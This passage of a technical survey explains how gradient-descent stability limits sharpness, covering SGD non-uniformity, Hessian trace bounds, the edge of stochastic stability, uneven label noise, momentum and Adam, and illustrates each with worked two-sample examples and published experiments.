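Two minima can therefore be equally sharp without being equally stable. In an example by Wu and colleagues, a function of one variable has minima at 0 and 1, both with sharpness 2. At 0, both samples have curvature 2, while at 1 their curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8. (The paper gives half these curvatures, but its value of 1.8 for s is correct.) With η = 0.7, full-batch descent stays at whichever minimum it starts near, while SGD leaves the minimum at 1 and converges to the one at 0.

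They then tested the idea on a network with about 900,000 weights and 1,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Full-batch training with η = 0.1 brought the network close to a minimum with sharpness 19.7, just under the threshold of 20, and non-uniformity s = 45.2. They continued from there with the same step size but only one or four images per batch, which lowers the limit on s to 10 or 20, respectively. The training accuracy dropped abruptly within a few steps, and SGD then converged to a flatter minimum. Accuracy on new images rose slightly, from 80.0% to 80.7% with one image per batch and 80.4% with four.

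In a second version of the experiment, Wu and colleagues added 200 images with random labels. Full-batch training found a minimum with a non-uniformity of 51.7. SGD left this minimum with batches of 4 but stayed there with batches of 100, for which the non-uniformity limit is about 100. Wu and colleagues argue that noise alone could not explain such a fast escape, because the time random noise needs to push the weights out of a stable minimum grows exponentially.

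The agreement is better than the theorem guarantees. With more than one weight, the condition behind these limits is sufficient but not necessary for mean-square stability, so a minimum that violates it could still be stable. For small batches, s was well below its limit. On CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01 and batches of four, s ended near 100, half the limit, compared with about 350 for full-batch training.

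Smaller batches also led to lower sharpness, although the two conditions do not require this. Wu and colleagues observed that sharpness and non-uniformity were roughly proportional in the networks they trained, so limiting one also limited the other. This proportionality does not follow from their theory.

Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, later derived the exact mean-square limit on η for any number of weights. They proved that reducing the batch size can only lower this limit, though their analysis suggests that it is often close to the full-batch limit even for moderate batches. For example, in a large data set with equal numbers of the two samples above, the limit is 0.244 for batches of one, 0.345 for batches of four and 0.385 for batches of sixteen, compared with 0.4 for the full data set.

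### From the largest eigenvalue to the trace

Full-batch stability limits only the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that mean-square stability with one example per batch limits the sum of all the eigenvalues, the trace:

trace of the Hessian ≤ 2/η.

For squared error, the argument is short. Let g be the gradient of the output for one example with respect to all the weights. At an exact fit, the Hessian of that example's loss is ggᵀ, so the trace of the full Hessian is the mean of ‖g‖² over the examples. Start with errors of mean square 1 in every direction. One step of SGD changes the total mean square by

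−2η · mean(‖g‖²) + η² · mean(‖g‖⁴).

At a stable minimum this cannot be positive. The bound then follows because the mean of ‖g‖⁴ is at least the square of the mean of ‖g‖².

The last step discards the variation between examples. In the two-sample case, the mean of ‖g‖⁴ is 41 and the square of the mean of ‖g‖² is 25. The trace bound therefore gives only η ≤ 0.4, the full-batch limit, so satisfying the bound is necessary but not sufficient for stability.

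The bound is exact when the examples' gradients differ in direction but not in length. Suppose N examples have perpendicular gradients, each with squared length h. Every nonzero eigenvalue of the full Hessian is then h/N, so full-batch descent is stable for η below 2N/h. SGD on one example at a time multiplies the error along that example's gradient by 1 − ηh, so it is stable only for η below 2/h. With 1,000 examples, this limit is 1,000 times lower than the full-batch one. Batches of 16 raise it only 16-fold, so moderate batches do not always come close to the full-batch limit.

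Wu and Su derived a weaker condition for weights that are still moving through a region of low loss. It limits the square root of the sum of the Hessian's squared eigenvalues to a constant divided by η, provided that the gradient noise is sufficiently aligned with the Hessian.

Wu and Su also examined the trace bound in diagonal linear networks, whose output a₁b₁x₁ + … + a_db_dx_d is a sum of many two-weight products. For white inputs, the trace is roughly the sum of aⱼ² + bⱼ² over all pairs, while the largest eigenvalue depends only on the largest of these terms. The trace bound therefore pushes every pair towards balance. In experiments with 1,000 inputs and 300 examples, SGD ended with a trace close to 2/η at every step size. In a separate test, SGD reached nearly balanced pairs however unbalanced they were at the start, while full-batch descent did not. Wu and Su also use the trace bound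 to derive stronger generalisation guarantees for SGD than for full-batch descent.

When Wu and Su trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units, the trace fell throughout training and ended just below 2/η. A stability limit explains why SGD cannot settle above that value, but not why the trace was already falling long before the weights were near a minimum. Wu and Su capped the length of each gradient to keep these runs from diverging early, and the cap had no effect after about 4,000 steps.

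### The edge of stochastic stability

In full-batch training, the sharpness of image classifiers rises to 2/η and stays there. Under SGD it usually levels off lower, and the smaller the batches, the lower it stays. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that settles at 2/η instead. They found it in the curvature that each mini-batch loss has along its own gradient. Writing L_B for the loss on batch B and H_B for its Hessian, they define

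Batch Sharpness = E[∇L_Bᵀ H_B ∇L_B] / E[‖∇L_B‖²],

where E is the average over random batches.

The experiments used fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with squared error, mostly on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Batch Sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there while the loss kept falling. The level did not depend on the batch size.

SGD with a fixed step size always jitters when the batches disagree, even in a very flat valley, and some measures of this jitter equal 2/η automatically, so a value near 2/η does not by itself prove that curvature limits training. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore changed the batch size or step size partway through training. When they reduced the batch size after Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η, the loss spiked and Batch Sharpness settled at 2/η again. Full-batch sharpness could not have caused the spike, because it was already below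 2/η and the switch itself left it unchanged. Increasing the batch size or reducing the step size started a new phase of progressive sharpening.

They also compared SGD with full-batch descent plus artificial noise. Randomly reweighting the individual examples kept the full-batch sharpness below 2/η, but adding Gaussian noise did not. The two-sample example suggests why. Adding a random number to the gradient shifts θ but leaves its multiplier at 1 − 5η, so the limit on η remains 0.4. Only noise that changes the curvature from step to step can lower that limit.

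They prove that if Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a margin proportional to η, the mean square of the mini-batch gradients grows exponentially in the quadratic approximation. The margin matters because SGD can remain stable when Batch Sharpness is slightly above 2/η. In the two-sample example, Batch Sharpness is 365/41, about 8.9, which equals 2/η at η ≈ 0.225, but SGD is stable in mean square up to 0.244.

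No formula yet predicts where the full-batch sharpness levels off. Andreyev and Beneventano found that this level depends on the run's history and does not follow a power law in the batch size. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a mechanism for the gap.

### Uneven label noise and sharper minima

The stability results above concern solutions that fit every label. If the labels contain noise that the network cannot fit, the mini-batch gradients do not vanish at the minima, so SGD keeps drifting along the set of minima. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu and colleagues conclude that in deep linear networks this drift can lead to sharper minima.

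They do not analyse SGD step by step. They build on earlier work in which SGD with small steps behaves like descent on the modified loss

L(θ) + (η/4) · E‖∇L_B(θ)‖².

In the limit η → 0, the minima of this loss are the global minima of L where the mini-batch gradients fluctuate least. The whole result depends on the assumption that SGD ends at such a point. In full-batch training, the extra term is zero at every minimum, so it does not distinguish between them.

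Sharpness, measured here by the trace of the Hessian, weights the sensitivity of every output equally, while the fluctuation weights each output's sensitivity by the variance of its label noise. If the noise is independent and equally strong in all outputs, the two are proportional, and the minimum with the least fluctuation is also the flattest. If the noise is uneven, they are no longer proportional, and the minimum with the least fluctuation may not be the flattest.

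Suppose a two-layer network has white inputs, two outputs and the identity matrix as its target, and the label noise has standard deviation 1 in the first output and 10 in the second. At the flattest minimum, both layers are the identity and the trace is 8. The formula by Xu and colleagues gives a trace of 18.7 for the minimum that SGD selects. The trace is higher because the second layer's gradient contains every first-layer signal multiplied by the noise of every output, so even the signal for the quiet output adds to the fluctuation through the noisy output. Shrinking that signal reduces the fluctuation, but the second-layer weight then has to grow from 1 to about 2.7 to compensate. As the noise becomes more uneven, the selected trace grows without limit.

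In Xu and colleagues' experiments with linear networks, SGD converged to the flattest minima when the noise was even and to sharper ones when it was uneven. The sharpening stopped when they switched to full-batch updates. More uneven noise also led to sharper solutions in fully connected, recurrent and Transformer networks, for both regression and classification.

The result of Xu and colleagues is compatible with the stability results. Stability limits sharpness at a given step size, and the fluctuation affects where SGD settles below that limit. A theory for η → 0 has no such limit, so its prediction of arbitrarily sharp minima cannot hold at a fixed step size. Xu and colleagues say that large steps might suppress the tendency toward sharp minima. Their result refutes the claim that SGD always moves toward flat minima. SGD does so when the stability limit forces the weights out of sharp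 regions or, in their model, when the label noise is even.

### Momentum

Gradient descent with momentum adds up past gradients in a vector v and moves along it:

v → βv + ∇L(θ),
θ → θ − ηv,

with β often set to 0.9. If the gradient alternates between g and −g, successive contributions partly cancel, and v settles into alternating between g/(1 + β) and −g/(1 + β). This is what happens at the stability threshold, so in full-batch training momentum raises the threshold from 2/η to

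2(1 + β)/η.

Nesterov's version evaluates the gradient at a point shifted by the momentum term. Its threshold is 2(1 + β)/((1 + 2β)η), which for β = 0.9 is about 1.36/η, lower than the threshold without momentum. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that in full-batch training with either form of momentum, the sharpness rises to that method's threshold and stays near it.

With small batches momentum has the opposite effect. The differences between batches do not alternate in sign, so v accumulates them instead of cancelling them. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, derived the exact mean-square limit for one weight:

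1/η_max = a/(2(1 + β)) + s²/(2a(1 − β)),

where a is the mean and s² the variance of the batch curvature. In the two-sample example, β = 0.9 raises the full-batch limit from 0.4 to 0.76 but lowers the mini-batch limit from 0.244 to about 0.058.

Image classifiers followed the same pattern. Batch Sharpness settled near 2(1 − β)/η for batches of up to about 16 images and near 2(1 + β)/η for large ones, with a broad transition in between. For β = 0.9, the large-batch level is 19 times the small-batch level. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 partway through a small-batch run made the loss spike, as it would if the limit had dropped below the current curvature.

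No theorem directly links Batch Sharpness to instability for gradient descent with momentum, and Andreyev and colleagues call it an empirical indicator. They also define it slightly differently, calculating the ratio for each batch and then averaging the ratios. In the two-sample example, their definition gives 5 instead of 8.9, so it would not show that small batches lower the limit.

### Adam and other adaptive methods

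Adam, an optimiser that is common in training language models, divides the gradient of each weight by a running estimate of its recent size. Weights with small gradients thus take relatively larger steps. The relevant curvature is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after the same rescaling. Adam also averages past gradients with a momentum parameter β₁. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the full-batch threshold as

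(2/η) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

or 38/η for β₁ = 0.9. The extra factor 1/(1 − β₁), compared with ordinary momentum, arises because Adam takes an average of past gradients and not their sum. In 2022, Cohen and colleagues found that the preconditioned sharpness in full-batch Adam training settles at this threshold. The ordinary sharpness can keep rising, because the rescaling adapts to it.

Wu, Ma and E anticipated this weakness of the limit in 2018. If an adaptive method rescales the gradient using a close approximation of the Hessian, nearly every minimum is stable for η up to 2. They tested L-BFGS, which approximates the Hessian from past gradients, on FashionMNIST images, some with random labels. It found a minimum with 69.5% accuracy on new images. Full-batch descent and SGD both left that minimum for flatter ones, with accuracies of 70.8% and 73.3% respectively. Wu, Ma and E suspected, but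 did not establish, that this explains why adaptive methods sometimes generalise worse.

The stability threshold for Adam with mini-batches is not known. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that, in a residual network trained with batches of 1,000 images, the preconditioned sharpness was proportional to 1/η, as at an edge of stability, but reached only 16% to 27% of 38/η. A preconditioned version of Batch Sharpness levelled off at about 3/η to 4/η. The small-batch formula for momentum would give 2/η if it carried over to Adam's averaging.

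Meterez and colleagues tested stability directly in a language model with 150 million parameters, trained with Adam on 3 billion tokens (pieces of text). At several points during training, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and froze Adam's rescaling. They then trained on this approximation with step sizes and batch sizes between a quarter and four times the original values, and recorded which runs diverged. With batches of 1 and 64 text sequences, the model was at a stochastic edge, where noise between batches sets the limit. With batches of 1,024, it was at the deterministic edge known from full-batch training. They had to remove the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature, because otherwise nearly all settings diverged after a single spike.

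According to Meterez and colleagues, Cai and colleagues (2026) found an edge of stability in larger language models with large batches but not with small ones. Meterez and colleagues attribute the difference to Cai and colleagues having varied only the step size. This does not fully explain it, because a larger step should also cross a limit set by noise, as it does in the two-sample example. The two groups also approximated the loss differently.
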